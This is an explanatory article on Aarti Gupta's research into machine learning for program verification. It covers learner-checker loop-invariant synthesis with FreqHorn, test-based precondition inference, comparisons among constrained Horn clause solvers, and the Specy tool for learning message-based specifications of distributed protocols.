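# Aarti Gupta's research on machine learning for program verification

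## The research programme and the division of work between learner and checker

Aarti Gupta is a professor of computer science at Princeton University who works on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program, chip or network meets its requirements. She received her doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University in 1994. She then spent two decades in industry, where she led a verification group at NEC Labs America, before joining Princeton as a full professor in January 2015. Part of her work since then uses machine learning to find the formulas and proofs that people would otherwise write by hand for verification.

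Gupta's stated aim predates her work on machine learning. In Princeton University's *Aarti Gupta Joins Computer Science Department from NEC Labs* (2015), she described her research as a way to manage the complexity of large systems, and warned that failing to do so slows innovation, costs money and, in the worst cases, leads to deaths. At NEC she had worked on F-Soft, a platform for analysing C and C++ programs. David Walker, a new colleague at Princeton, said in the same notice that many analysis techniques work on tens of thousands of lines of code, and that before F-Soft he would not have thought it possible to analyse millions.

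Scale was also the argument for her National Science Foundation project "Driving Learning for Program Verification", which Princeton University lists as running from September 2015 to August 2019 with Gupta as principal investigator. The project's abstract, reproduced in the researcher database Academic Tree, describes modular verification as essential for large software. In modular verification, a tool proves each procedure separately, using its precondition (what must hold before the code runs) and postcondition (what must hold afterwards) and ignoring the code inside every other procedure. Somebody has to supply those conditions and an inductive invariant for each loop, which is a statement that is true when the loop starts and that every pass preserves.

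The project proposed to learn the invariants in a "teacher-learner setting". In each round, a learner proposes a formula, and a teacher, or checker, uses logic to test it. If the formula fails, the teacher returns concrete values that show where, and the learner adds them to its data and tries again. Open problems in 2015 included which language of formulas suits the boundary between two procedures and how to ensure that the rounds make progress. The project also planned to produce better data through directed testing, which automatically generates inputs that make a program behave in ways the learner has not yet seen. For concurrent programs, where the outcome can depend on the order in which threads act, the data would be sequences of events.

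### One loop and three guesses

Suppose a program sets x and y to 0, runs a loop that adds 1 to both variables on each of an unknown number of passes, and then asserts that x = y. The loop's precondition is x = 0 and y = 0, and its postcondition is x = y. Together they form its specification, a precise logical statement of what the program must do.

Running the program cannot settle the matter, because there is always a longer run. An inductive invariant can. Gurfinkel (2019), in *Machine Learning and Invariant Synthesis*, sets out the conditions that a candidate formula Inv has to meet, which for this loop come to:

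- x = 0 and y = 0 together imply Inv(x, y);
- Inv(x, y) implies Inv(x + 1, y + 1);
- Inv(x, y) implies x = y.

This is ordinary mathematical induction, and it covers infinitely many runs with three short implications. The verifier can check them with an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether some choice of values makes a logical formula true. An implication fails exactly when its premise can be true while its conclusion is false, so the verifier gives the solver the premise together with the negated conclusion. If the solver finds values, they are a counterexample. If it proves that none exist, the implication holds for all values.

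Suppose the learner has seen one run, in which (x, y) went through (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). At least three simple formulas fit these values.

| Guess | True at the start | Preserved by each pass | Implies x = y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x = y | yes | yes | yes |
| x ≤ 2 | yes | no: x = 2 becomes 3 | no |
| x ≥ 0 | yes | yes | no: x = 0, y = 1 |

The guess x ≤ 2 only happens to fit the data. A directed test that ran the loop once more would produce (3, 3) and eliminate it before the solver had to. No test can eliminate x ≥ 0, because it is true of every run. However, it is too weak, since it allows the state x = 0, y = 1, which the program never reaches. A tool can still keep it as a partial result, because joining two preserved statements with "and" gives another preserved statement.

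This example is easier to verify than most programs because the assertion itself serves as the invariant. If the assertion were x·y ≥ 0 instead, it would still hold in every run, but it would fail the preservation check because the state (−2, 0) satisfies it and one pass through the loop leads to (−1, 1), which does not. A checker can therefore reject a true statement. Proving x·y ≥ 0 requires a stronger formula that does not appear in the program text, and the learner's job is to find one. Here x = y works, since it makes the product a square.

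### Proved, and true of the observed traces

Before any check, the learner in the example had no evidence in favour of x = y over x ≤ 2, because both fit all three recorded states. Data alone can show only that a formula is true of the observed traces, where a trace is the record of one run. If a checker proves the formula, it also holds in the runs nobody has observed.

A verification method is sound if whatever it reports as proved is true of the model it was given. In a learner-checker arrangement, soundness depends only on the checker. The learner may be a crude enumeration of formulas or a large neural network, and it may be wrong most of the time. A bad guess wastes computing time but cannot produce a false proof. It is therefore reasonable to use machine learning, despite its unreliability, in a method meant to give certainty.

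A proof applies to a model of the program, however, and the model may simplify. Over the unbounded integers, every pass preserves x ≥ 0. On a machine with 32-bit signed numbers that wrap around, adding 1 to 2,147,483,647 gives a negative number, so the formula fails. The formula x = y still holds because both variables wrap at the same moment. *Solving Constrained Horn Clauses Using Syntax and Data* (2018), which Gupta co-wrote with Fedyukovich, Prabhu and others, presents a version of the invariant finder FreqHorn that has this limit. It reasons about mathematical integers, and the paper leaves fixed-width machine numbers to future work.

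The proof also shows only that the program meets its specification. If the programmer meant y to grow twice as fast as x, the proof that x = y is still valid, but the program is wrong. The proof also doesn't show that the loop ends, which the assertion did not require.

Luan and Li (2025) note in *Inferring Loop Invariants for Program Verification* that finding loop invariants is undecidable, so no algorithm can succeed on every program. Fedyukovich and colleagues prove that FreqHorn's search makes finitely many attempts and that, when it reports success, the formulas it has collected solve the problem. But the search can also stop with the answer "unknown", and they write that the approach is "not guaranteed to find an invariant". An "unknown" answer is not evidence that the program has a bug.

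### A forerunner at NEC: preconditions from tests

Gupta had worked with learned formulas well before the NSF project, but in that work no checker verified them. At NEC, she co-wrote *Dynamic Inference of Likely Data Preconditions over Predicates by Tree Learning* (Sankaranarayanan, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2008), which set out to recover the preconditions of C library functions by running them. The paper's running example is strcpy, which copies the string b into the array a. C does not check array sizes, so a careless call writes or reads past the end of an array.

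The tool first attaches hidden quantities to each pointer, chiefly the allocated size of its array and the length of its string (the position of the null character that ends it). It then generates simple predicates over these quantities, mostly comparisons of two of them, such as "the size of a is at most the length of b". A truth assignment makes each predicate true or false. Many assignments contradict themselves, as when a > b and b > c are true and a > c is false, and a solver removes these. The tool used 19 predicates for strcpy, and only 150 of the 524,288 combinations were possible.

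For each possible assignment, the solver supplies concrete values. The tool builds matching inputs and runs the function on them, about a thousand times per assignment, while a memory checker checks for accesses outside the arrays. For example, if b has an array of size 4 and a string length of 5, the string has no terminator inside its array, so strcpy continues past the end. The tool marks the assignment as an error if any run makes an out-of-bounds access, and as safe if every run succeeds.

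The result is a table with a row for each assignment and a verdict at the end of the row, and a decision tree has to compress it into a formula. The tree-building algorithm, ID3, picks the predicate that best separates safe rows from failing ones, splits the table on it, and repeats on each part. "Best" has an exact meaning. If a fraction q of the rows in a table are safe, the entropy of the table is

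H(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q),

which is zero when all the rows agree and largest when they divide evenly. ID3 chooses the predicate whose split brings the largest drop from the entropy of the table to the weighted average entropy of its two parts. The bias is towards short trees, on the reasoning that real preconditions involve few predicates. For strcpy two were enough: b's string must end inside b's own array, and a's array must be larger than the length of b's string. The manual requires the same.

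Sankaranarayanan and colleagues report an exact precondition for 28 of 30 functions. The two failures, strcat and strncat, append one string to another, so a safe call needs room for the sum of two lengths. The tool's predicates compared quantities only in pairs, so the learner could not express this condition and produced one that was safe but stricter than necessary. They sketched a fix that fits a plane between the safe and failing inputs and turns it into a new predicate. Sharma (2016), in *Data-driven precondition inference with learned features*, later extended this idea with PIE, which creates new predicates whenever the existing ones are insufficient.

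The test data mattered as much as the vocabulary. When the tool filled its strings with random characters, it inferred looser preconditions than the manual's for fourteen functions. Two random strings almost never match, so a comparison function stops at the first character and never reaches the unsafe part of the array. Drawing the characters from a pool of about ten made matches common, and all fourteen preconditions then agreed with the manual without any change to the learner.

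In the data behind a learned precondition, a failing row is certain because a run failed, but a safe row means only that about a thousand runs did not fail. For the larger functions, the tool also sampled only about 300 assignments and relied on the tree to generalise to the rest. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues therefore called their preconditions "likely" and named full verification as the eventual remedy for gaps in the testing. *Program Structure Aware Precondition Generation* (2023) applies the same qualification to all test-based methods, describing their preconditions as correct "modulo a test generator", that is, true of the observed traces.

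The 2008 paper also explains why loop invariants are harder to learn than preconditions. Testing a function can yield both positive and negative examples, because some inputs work and others cause a crash. Running a loop only shows states that the program reaches, and no number of runs can show that a state is unreachable, so a learner that relies on runs alone gets no negative examples. A checker can provide some through its counterexamples, as the solver did when it produced x = 0, y = 1 against the guess x ≥ 0.

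### Two current lines of work

Gupta now divides her work on learning between two projects. SyLVer, short for "Synthesis, Learning, and Verification", continues the 2015 programme. Gupta writes in *Projects and Selected Publications* that it aims to make solver-based verification scale better "by combining deductive learning with learning on data and examples". Solvers already learn deductively, and the 2008 tool relied on this. When a truth assignment contradicted itself, the solver isolated the few predicates responsible and ruled out every other assignment that contained the same clash. SyLVer's two listed applications are invariant generation, which is FreqHorn's task, and program security. The project's publications also include Specy, which learns specifications from the messages that the parts of a distributed system exchange.

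The newer line, "Formal Methods with and for Machine Learning", brings in language models. It includes Goedel-Code-Prover, which trains a model to write machine-checked proofs about code, and *Theory-Level Autoformalization*, a position paper by Min, He and colleagues (2026) that argues for translating whole theories into machine-checkable form instead of isolated statements. The "for" in the project's name refers to using verification to serve AI. Gupta has co-written work on verifying neural networks, and *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) checks an AI agent's plan against formal rules before the agent acts, though its guarantee holds only as far as the descriptions of the agent's tools are accurate.

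Gupta has explained only briefly in print why she joins the two fields. The 2015 abstract states that automatic verifiers already depend on various kinds of learning to cope with large programs, so learning from data is more an extension of existing practice than a break with it. For language models, the emphasis shifts from scale to trust. Generative tools are spreading through software development, and Gupta's graduate seminar description, *Formal methods with-and-for machine learning* (2026), presents logic-based methods as a way to get both productivity and correctness from them.

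## Learning loop invariants from program text and program runs

The loop that added 1 to x and y needed one invariant. A program with several loops needs one for each, and the invariants have to fit together, because whatever holds when one loop ends is the starting point of the next. Fedyukovich and colleagues addressed this problem in 2018 by extending FreqHorn, which until then had handled only one loop at a time. Their running example has three:

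```
x = 0; y = 0; n = any integer >= 0; m = n;
while (n != 0) { n--; either x++ or y++; }
while (x != 0) { m--; x--; }
while (y != 0) { m--; y--; }
assert (m == 0);
```

The n-loop divides n units unpredictably between x and y. The x-loop and the y-loop then subtract those units from m one at a time. Since m started equal to n, it should end at 0.

### The program as a set of implications

FreqHorn takes as input a system of constrained Horn clauses (CHCs), which are logical implications that contain unknown predicates. Here the unknowns are the invariants of the three loops, InvN, InvX and InvY, and each clause covers one piece of the program:

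- start: x = 0, y = 0, m = n and m ≥ 0 imply InvN(x, y, m, n);
- a pass of the n-loop: InvN(x, y, m, n) and n ≠ 0 imply both InvN(x + 1, y, m, n − 1) and InvN(x, y + 1, m, n − 1);
- from the n-loop to the x-loop: InvN(x, y, m, n) and n = 0 imply InvX(x, y, m, n);
- a pass of the x-loop: InvX(x, y, m, n) and x ≠ 0 imply InvX(x − 1, y, m − 1, n);
- from the x-loop to the y-loop: InvX(x, y, m, n) and x = 0 imply InvY(x, y, m, n);
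- a pass of the y-loop: InvY(x, y, m, n) and y ≠ 0 imply InvY(x, y − 1, m − 1, n);
- the assertion: InvY(x, y, m, n) and y = 0 imply m = 0.

With a single loop, the clauses would be only the three checks on an invariant. A solution assigns each unknown a formula so that all seven implications are true. One solution uses x + y + n = m for the n-loop, adds n = 0 for the x-loop, and also adds x = 0 for the y-loop. When the y-loop ends, y is also 0, so m must be 0.

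FreqHorn collects lemmas, which are sets of simple formulas, one per loop, that satisfy every clause except possibly the assertion. As with a single loop, the tool can build the solution by joining lemmas with "and". It can therefore keep x + y + n = m for all three loops, which is true everywhere and needed for the proof but does not prove the assertion alone. A naive search that guessed all three formulas at once and started again whenever an implication failed would reject it.

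### Candidates from the text and from the data

FreqHorn takes its first candidates, or seeds, from the program text. It splits each clause into separate conditions and assigns a condition to a loop if the condition uses only that loop's variables. For the n-loop this gives x = 0, y = 0, m = n, m ≥ 0, n ≠ 0 and n = 0. Some of these are useless as invariants, but programmers tend to write down the comparisons that matter, and extracting them takes very little computation.

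The equation x + y + n = m appears nowhere in the text, so it has to come from data. FreqHorn does not run the program to get the data. It writes a formula that describes one path (enter the n-loop, make two passes, leave) and asks an SMT solver for values that satisfy it. The solver might return these values:

| Point on the path | x | y | m | n |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| before the first pass | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
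| before the second pass | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| on leaving the loop | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The tool then looks for coefficients a, b, c and d such that ax + by + cm + dn = 0 in every row. Each row gives one linear equation in the coefficients:

- 2c + 2d = 0
- b + 2c + d = 0
- a + b + 2c = 0

The first gives c = −d, the second then gives b = d, and the third gives a = d. Up to scaling, the only solution is x + y − m + n = 0, the required equation. FreqHorn does this by Gauss-Jordan elimination, the standard method for solving linear systems. Adding columns for products such as xy or x² would let the same calculation find polynomial equations. Adding a column of 1s, for a constant term, would also let it find m = 2. That equation fits all three rows only because the solver happened to choose n = 2, and the checker is there to catch such coincidences.

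Fedyukovich and colleagues collect this data separately for each loop. A path through the whole program gives a large formula, and the pass counts of its loops must be consistent with each other. For instance, if the n-loop and the x-loop both make n passes, the y-loop must make none. Treating each loop separately avoids both problems, but the solver may then start a later loop from values the program never reaches, and the data will lack relations that earlier loops set up.

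FreqHorn uses the seeds to build a grammar for each loop. The grammar is a set of rules that generates all the seeds and also "mutants", which are formulas of similar shape. For example, a grammar that generates m ≥ 0 and x = 0 might also generate x ≥ 0. The grammars contain no "and" because the tool joins lemmas itself, and each grammar generates only finitely many formulas.

### Passing a candidate from loop to loop

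The proof needs n = 0 as a lemma for the x-loop and the y-loop, but FreqHorn gets it as a seed from the program text only for the n-loop, where it is the exit test. Sampling the three grammars independently would rarely produce formulas that fit together. FreqHorn therefore samples a formula for one loop and computes what it implies for the others.

Suppose the n-loop has the candidate C. The forward candidate for the x-loop describes every state that the program can enter from a state satisfying C:

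there exist x, y, m, n such that C(x, y, m, n), n = 0, and x′ = x, y′ = y, m′ = m, n′ = n.

The primed variables are the values on entry to the x-loop. Quantifier elimination rewrites the formula without the old variables, and with n = 0 as the candidate, the result is n′ = 0. Neither of the later loops changes n, so the same method gives n = 0 for the y-loop. The tool has thus inferred a postcondition for the code between two loops. It can also infer a precondition by working backwards, collecting the states from which some step leads to a state that satisfies the candidate. The backward result is less reliable, because another step from the same state may lead to one that does not.

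The solver then checks the candidates against the clauses. At the n-loop, n = 0 fails because n may start at 2. FreqHorn weakens the failed candidate to "true", which places no constraint on n, and checks again, since other candidates may have relied on the one it dropped. The result is "true" for the n-loop and n = 0 for the other two, which is a valid set of lemmas. If every candidate weakens to "true", the guess has produced no useful lemma, and FreqHorn samples another. In either case, it never tries the same formula again.

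The equation x + y + n = m holds at all three loops because each loop pass either moves a unit from n to x or y, or removes one from both sides of the equation. The y-loop also starts with x = 0, which follows from the x-loop's exit test. Finally, the solver searches for values that satisfy all the y-loop's lemmas together with y = 0 and m ≠ 0, and finds none, which completes the proof.

FreqHorn's search always ends, and any positive answer is a real solution (Theorem 2 of the 2018 paper). The search ends because each grammar is finite and the tool uses each candidate only once. If FreqHorn exhausts the grammars before it finds enough lemmas, it returns "unknown".

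### What the 2018 evaluation measured

Fedyukovich and colleagues tested FreqHorn on 101 CHC systems, each with at least two unknown predicates and a known solution. They took some from the research literature and wrote others themselves, so the set may favour their method. Twenty of the systems involved nonlinear arithmetic, such as products of variables. They compared FreqHorn with three symbolic solvers, which derive invariants by logical reasoning without a separate stage of guessing from data. Spacer and μZ unwind loops step by step and generalise from failed counterexamples, and Eldarica generalises from proofs about finite parts of the program. FreqHorn had five minutes per system.

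| Tool | Solved, of 101 |
| --- | --- |
| FreqHorn | 81 |
| FreqHorn without propagation | 56 |
| FreqHorn without data | 60 |
| FreqHorn without text | 37 |
| Eldarica | 71 |
| Spacer | 45 |
| μZ | 42 |

Seeds from the program text helped FreqHorn more than seeds from data. It found 44 fewer solutions without the text seeds and 21 fewer without the data seeds, and on 15 systems it was faster without the data. Without propagation, it found 25 fewer solutions and was on average three times slower.

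FreqHorn was the only tool to solve 16 of the systems, ten of them nonlinear, but Eldarica solved 12 that FreqHorn did not. Fedyukovich and colleagues attributed all 20 of FreqHorn's failures to disjunctive invariants, which need an "or".

Some loop invariants need an "or", as a program in *A Data-Driven CHC Solver* (Zhu, Magill and Jagannathan, 2018) shows. The program sets x to 0 and y to any integer. Each pass moves y one step towards 0 and x one step in the opposite direction, then asserts that x ≠ 0. If y starts at 2, the loop reaches (x, y) = (2, 0). If y starts at −2, the loop begins at (0, −2). Any conjunction of linear inequalities that admits both points also admits their midpoint, (1, −1), and from there the next pass sets x to 0 and breaks the assertion. The invariant therefore has to require that x and y are either both at least 0 or both at most 0. FreqHorn forms an "and" by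 accumulating lemmas, but it has to find an "or" within a single candidate.

### Arrays and component boundaries

Proving a property of an array of unknown size requires an invariant that covers all its elements, but the program text mentions only the element that the loop is visiting. *Quantified Invariants via Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (Fedyukovich, Prabhu and colleagues, 2019) extended FreqHorn to invariants of the form "for every index j in this range, this property holds of element j".

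Their example starts with m = 0 and scans an array A of size N from the last element to the first, lowering m to A[i] whenever m > A[i]. A second loop writes A[i] − m into an array B in reverse order, and a third adds up B. The assertion is that the sum is not negative. For the scanning loop, FreqHorn finds the range by analysing the counter: i starts at N − 1 and decreases, so the elements already visited have indices j with i < j < N. It takes the property from the code. The negation of the test m > A[i], with j in place of i, is m ≤ A[j]. The candidate is therefore

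for all j, if i < j < N then m ≤ A[j].

At the start the range is empty, so the candidate is trivially true. After a pass, the new m is the smaller of the old m and A[i], so it is no larger than A[i] or any element visited earlier. SMT solvers often struggle with "for all", but here the solver can reduce the question to integer comparisons. Fedyukovich and colleagues attribute much of the method's success to this, because candidates that index the array the way the program does tend to simplify in the same way.

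Once the loop ends, propagation turns the candidate into a statement about the whole array, with 0 ≤ j < N. If a later loop overwrites the array, that statement may fail, and the tool then weakens it to cover only the elements that loop has not yet reached. The 2018 rule would have weakened it further, to "true".

The 2019 test set contained 137 safe C programs, mostly standard array tasks such as copying, finding a minimum and sorting, with a limit of 100 seconds each. FreqHorn solved 129, VeriAbs 108, Spacer 81, VIAP 70 and Booster 48. VeriAbs and VIAP each wrongly reported one program as unsafe, and Booster did so for two. FreqHorn outputs its invariant, which any SMT solver can recheck, whereas VeriAbs by design produces no such evidence. However, VeriAbs solved several programs by first merging their loops. Without merging, these programs have no invariant of the form FreqHorn allows.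 FreqHorn also assumes that each loop steps through its arrays with a single counter.

The same approach applies to the interfaces between components, which Gupta's 2015 project addressed. A checker that examines a hardware module alone has to allow for every possible input, including inputs that the rest of the chip never sends, and these cause false alarms. *Synthesizing Environment Invariants for Modular Hardware Verification* (2020), which Gupta wrote with Zhang, Yang and others, automatically generates formulas called environment invariants that rule out such inputs. The software counterpart is a procedure summary, a formula relating a procedure's inputs to its outputs that callers can use in place of its code. Summaries need clauses with two or more unknowns in the premise, one for the caller and one for the procedure it calls. The 2018 version of FreqHorn handled these only partly,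 because backward propagation gives a joint condition on the unknowns without showing how to divide it between them. Pick, Fedyukovich and Gupta worked on summaries in *Unbounded Procedure Summaries from Bounded Environments* (2021). The machines in a distributed system interact through messages, and Gupta's group uses a different learner there.

### How much of this is machine learning

FreqHorn solves linear equations exactly and samples formulas from a grammar. It trains no model and carries nothing over from one program to the next. Luo and Si (2023), in *Chronosymbolic Learning*, classify it as a synthesis tool and reserve the term "induction" for solvers that learn a classifier from examples. FreqHorn does learn in the broader sense of the 2015 project, because it forms general hypotheses from a few observed states and revises them when a checker rejects them.

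LinearArbitrary, the solver by Zhu and colleagues, is closer to ordinary machine learning. It labels states as good or bad and trains a support vector machine, a standard classifier, to separate them with a line. If some states are on the wrong side, it trains again on those and joins the lines with "and" and "or", so it can produce the disjunctions that FreqHorn lacks. It then uses a decision tree to select the most informative lines, with the same entropy measure as Gupta's 2008 precondition tool.

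Zhu and colleagues point out that machine learning normally accepts some errors on the training data in return for a simpler rule that generalises better, but an invariant with even one error is useless. FreqHorn avoids this problem by using linear algebra to propose only equations that every row of data satisfies. However, this method can get only equations from the data, so inequalities and case distinctions have to come from the program text.

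### The comparison with symbolic solvers

Luo and Si argue that data-driven solvers are promising but still perform much worse than symbolic ones. A classifier trained on samples can miss facts that are obvious from the clauses themselves. However, FreqHorn did better in their own tests than this criticism suggests. They tested several solvers on 288 arithmetic problems, 235 safe and 53 unsafe, with a limit of six minutes per problem. GSpacer is an improved version of Spacer, and Chronosymbolic is their own tool.

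| Solver | Safe, of 235 | Unsafe, of 53 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FreqHorn | 191 | 0 | 191 |
| LinearArbitrary | 148 | 39 | 187 |
| Spacer | 132 | 52 | 184 |
| GSpacer | 174 | 46 | 220 |
| Chronosymbolic | 189 | 48 | 237 |

FreqHorn's low total comes entirely from the unsafe programs, which have no invariant to find. FreqHorn has a separate procedure for those, which solved 50 of the 53. On safe programs, FreqHorn did better than every other solver in the table. The conditions favoured it, though, because its developers had assembled the collection and the problems were small. Luo and Si found that symbolic solvers have a clear advantage on the large systems with many true-or-false variables that make up most of CHC-COMP, the field's annual competition.

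Luo and Si's answer to their own objection is to combine the two approaches. A symbolic reasoner computes a safe zone S, the states that the program reaches within a few steps, and an unsafe zone U, the states from which it can violate the assertion within a few steps. A learner trains a classifier L on samples. The candidate invariant is

S or (L and not U),

so the classifier decides only the states that the reasoner has left open. With both zones removed, the tool solved 211 problems instead of 237, and with the learner removed it solved 131. Running the two parts side by side without any exchange solved 216, so much of the benefit comes from the exchange itself.

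FreqHorn has moved in the same direction. In a talk abstract in *Proceedings of the 12th Workshop on Horn Clauses for Verification and Synthesis* (De Angelis and Frohn, 2025), Fedyukovich says its grammars draw on syntax, data, and symbolic proofs about bounded runs. The tool now also handles tree-like data types and loops that behave differently in successive phases. Researchers have built other tools on it, including ones that prove termination, check program equivalence, and generate tests.

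It is unclear how FreqHorn compares with today's best solvers. It was not among the ten entrants listed for CHC-COMP 2025, where Golem, a symbolic solver, won the main integer tracks and Eldarica won the array tracks. In the preliminary results for 2026, Bajczi and Britikov (2026) name Eldarica as the overall winner among eight solvers. Eldarica solved ten fewer problems than FreqHorn in 2018, but both tools have changed since, so that result is weak evidence of how they would rank now.

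The competition has also started to check the solvers' answers. On about 20 tasks in 2026, some solvers reported a solution and others reported that none exists, so at least one solver was wrong on each task. A reported invariant is easy to check by substituting it into the clauses and giving the result to an independent SMT solver. When the organisers first tried this, the SMT solver Z3 confirmed all 1,457 of Golem's solutions and 3,365 of Eldarica's 3,893 (Ernst, Morales and Bajczi, 2025, *2025 Extended Report*). An unconfirmed solution may still be correct, since the SMT solver can fail to reach a verdict. *PyCHC* (Becchi, Blicha and colleagues, 2026) offers this kind of certification in a framework that works with different CHC solvers.

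CHC solvers have also made progress on machine arithmetic, which the 2018 version of FreqHorn left out. According to an abstract in *Horn Clauses for Verification and Synthesis*, the programme of the July 2026 HCVS workshop, Bembenek and Murray compiled 983 C invariant-inference benchmarks into executable code and encoded the results as CHCs over fixed-width numbers. A group of existing solvers together solved 59.5% of the problems from unoptimised code and 66.0% of those from optimised code. A leading verifier that works on the C source solved 60.1%.

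## Learning specifications from the messages of distributed systems

Someone has to write the assertion that FreqHorn tries to prove. This can be hard for a distributed system, in which several machines cooperate by sending messages, because messages arrive in many different orders, machines fail halfway through a task, and the developers may never have stated what should hold in every case. *Specy* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool of the same name that learns specifications from traces, which here are ordered records of messages. Mike He, one of Gupta's doctoral candidates, spoke about Specy at the OOPSLA programming conference in October 2026.

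Specy extends P, a language in which engineers model a distributed system as state machines that exchange messages. Amazon Web Services used P to check its S3 storage service when S3 moved to stronger consistency. In the "largely anecdotal" experience of He and colleagues, teams that use P spend a lot of time writing specifications that can be used for proofs, tests and monitoring alike.

### Rules about messages

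Many earlier tools learn facts about the global state, or the contents of every machine at one moment. No single machine has access to that state, and reconstructing it from logs takes a lot of work. Specy's formulas refer only to events, which are individual messages with their contents. A monitor can check such a formula wherever the messages pass. A formula learned on a model can also be checked on the real system if both exchange the same messages.

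Every formula follows one template:

for all events e: if G(e), then there exist events f such that W(e, f) and H(e, f).

G is the guard, the condition under which the rule applies. W describes a witness, another event that must exist, and H is the hypothesis, the relation that must then hold. The witness is optional, and without it the rule reads "for all events e, if G(e), then H(e)". Well-known rules from the literature fit the template:

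| Rule | Guard | Witness | Hypothesis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spanner (Google's database) | one transaction commits before another starts | none | the earlier one has the lower timestamp |
| Raft (keeps copies of a log identical) | two "elected" events have the same term number | none | they name the same leader |
| Firewall | the firewall lets a message in | an earlier "grant" event | the grant was for the message's sender |
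| Consensus | always applies | at least a quorum of earlier votes | the votes were for the value decided |

The words "for all" let a rule cover any number of machines. Dinv and LIDO, two earlier tools that also learn from runs, produce formulas for a system of fixed size, and the user has to generalise them by hand.

The template excludes properties in which "there exists" comes before "for all", such as "there is one route that all later messages agree on". It also has no explicit "or", the connective that was difficult for FreqHorn. Specy partly avoids this problem by splitting "if A or B, then H" into two rules, one with guard A and one with guard B.

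### From one trace to a rule

In the ring leader election protocol, each node has a unique number and sends messages only to the neighbour on its right. Every node first nominates itself by sending its own number as a vote. A node that receives a higher number than its own passes it on, and a node that receives a lower one sends its own number instead. If a node's own number comes back to it, no other node has a higher one, and it announces that it is the leader.

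In a ring of two nodes, numbered 1 and 2, both nodes nominate themselves. Node 2 answers the vote for 1 with another vote for 2, and node 1 passes the first vote for 2 back to node 2. The trace up to the election contains four nominations, with votes 2, 1, 2 and 2, followed by the announcement that node 2 is the leader.

Trying every combination of event types would take too long in a large protocol, so Specy uses causal links in the P code to choose which types to relate. It looks for places where a machine sends two messages in the same step, sends one message in response to another, or sends one before waiting for another. Here a node announces its victory while handling a nomination, so Specy pairs announcements with nominations. Without a P model, the user has to supply the links.

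For each pairing, Specy generates the simple predicates that the message fields allow and enumerates guards and witnesses built from them, starting with the smallest combinations. In the evaluation, it used at most two predicates in the guard, two in the witness condition and two quantities for the hypothesis to relate. One combination for the ring is the guard "the nomination came before the announcement" with the quantities "leader's number" and "vote".

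Specy then finds every pair of events in the trace that satisfies the guard and records the two quantities:

(2, 2), (2, 1), (2, 2), (2, 2).

It passes these pairs to Daikon, an older tool for detecting likely invariants. Daikon tests a stock of simple relations against recorded values and keeps those that no record contradicts. The second pair rules out "leader's number = vote", but "leader's number ≥ vote" fits all four. Specy puts the parts together:

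for every announcement and every nomination, if the nomination came first, then the leader's number is at least the vote.

A coincidence such as "the leader's number is 2" also fits this trace, but a trace from a larger ring would rule it out. The learner therefore needs traces from several configurations.

Rules with a witness need a different grouping. For each announcement, Specy pairs the leader's number with the votes of all earlier nominations, here 2 and the collection {2, 1, 2, 2}. Daikon detects that 2 is in the collection, which gives the rule that every announcement has an earlier nomination whose vote equals the leader's number. This method avoids a long "or" over the possible witnesses, but it limits the hypothesis to equalities. Specy can also infer rules about quorums by counting the matching witnesses in each collection.

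Specy learns a third rule by comparing announcements, which is that any two of them name the same leader. Together, the three rules mean that the ring elects one leader, which has the highest number and received at least one vote.

### Pruning the formulas

Daikon's output gave 479 formulas for the ring election alone. Specy removes comparisons that make no sense for the type of data, such as "less than or equal to" between two HTTP status codes. It then looks for redundant formulas, which are those where another formula has a weaker guard and an equally strong conclusion. For example, the leader's number is at least as large as every vote in the trace, including votes that arrive after the announcement, so the rule without a guard makes the guarded version above unnecessary.

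Specy first prunes formulas with a fast pass that treats each predicate as an opaque symbol and compares only which symbols occur where. It then uses the SMT solver Z3 to find implications that depend on the predicates' meaning, such as x < y implying x ≤ y. It also merges formulas that differ only in the order of their variables. These steps left 30 formulas for the ring. Across the 14 benchmarks, pruning reduced 10,836 formulas to 668, an average reduction of about 15-fold per benchmark.

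If a P model is available, Specy can test the remaining formulas with PChecker, P's model checker, which runs the model under many different message orders. PChecker falsified 69 of the 668 formulas on traces that the learner had not seen. He and colleagues give the rate as 9%, which matches the average of the benchmarks' individual rates, but these varied widely. Five benchmarks had no falsified formulas, while the most complex AWS protocol had 24 out of 89.

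### What the theorems guarantee

Specy has two soundness theorems, one for rules without a witness and one for rules with one. Let Σ be the set of all ways to fill a rule's variables with events from the traces so that the guard is true. Specy accepts a hypothesis only if it is true for every member of Σ or, in rules with a witness, if every member of Σ has a witness that makes it true. A proof by He and colleagues shows that Σ leaves out no matching events. Every formula that Specy learns from a set of traces is therefore true of every trace in that set.

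The theorems do not extend to other runs of the same system, as the 69 falsified formulas show. Specy's formulas are therefore only "likely" to hold, like the preconditions from 2008, even when PChecker does not falsify them, because PChecker also examines only some of the possible runs. A separate verifier has to prove them.

### Which known specifications it recovered

The 14 benchmarks consisted of eleven protocols from the literature and three that AWS teams had modelled for their own services. He and colleagues used PChecker to generate 10,000 traces, with three to five configurations of each protocol that varied the number of machines, inputs or failures. The target properties were those stated in the papers that introduced the protocols and, for the AWS systems, those the developers had written. Specy learned all of them. The paper reports a total of 43, but its counts for the individual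 benchmarks add up to 40.

Specy found 28 of the 43 without help. The other 15 required guidance from the user. For seven of these, the user had to name event types that the search for causal links had missed, which takes no code. Others required code that defines a new predicate or adds part of a machine's internal state to its messages. The added code was 56 lines for Chain Replication, 60 for Raft and 66 for an AWS transaction protocol.

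Some of this help contains much of what Specy is supposed to learn. To learn Raft's "log matching" property, which concerns the logs that different machines keep, Specy needed a predicate that checks whether two logs with the same entry at some position also agree at every earlier position. That is nearly the property itself, so a developer who can write the predicate already knows most of what Specy would report. The 28 unaided results are better evidence of how well the tool would work on a system without a written specification.

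Learning took from 6 minutes for the ring election to 70 minutes for Raft on a server with 96 processor cores. Raft's model, the largest of the 14 at 1,191 lines, includes machine crashes and unreliable networks.

### From a learned rule to a proof

A true rule about a protocol may fail the induction check, just as x·y ≥ 0 did for the simple loop. Suppose node 2 has announced its victory while a vote for 1 is on its way to node 1. There is only one leader so far, but node 1 will receive its own number and announce itself as well. The protocol never reaches this state, because node 2 always replaces a vote for 1 with a vote for 2. But the rule "there is only one leader" does not exclude it, so a proof needs further invariants that do.

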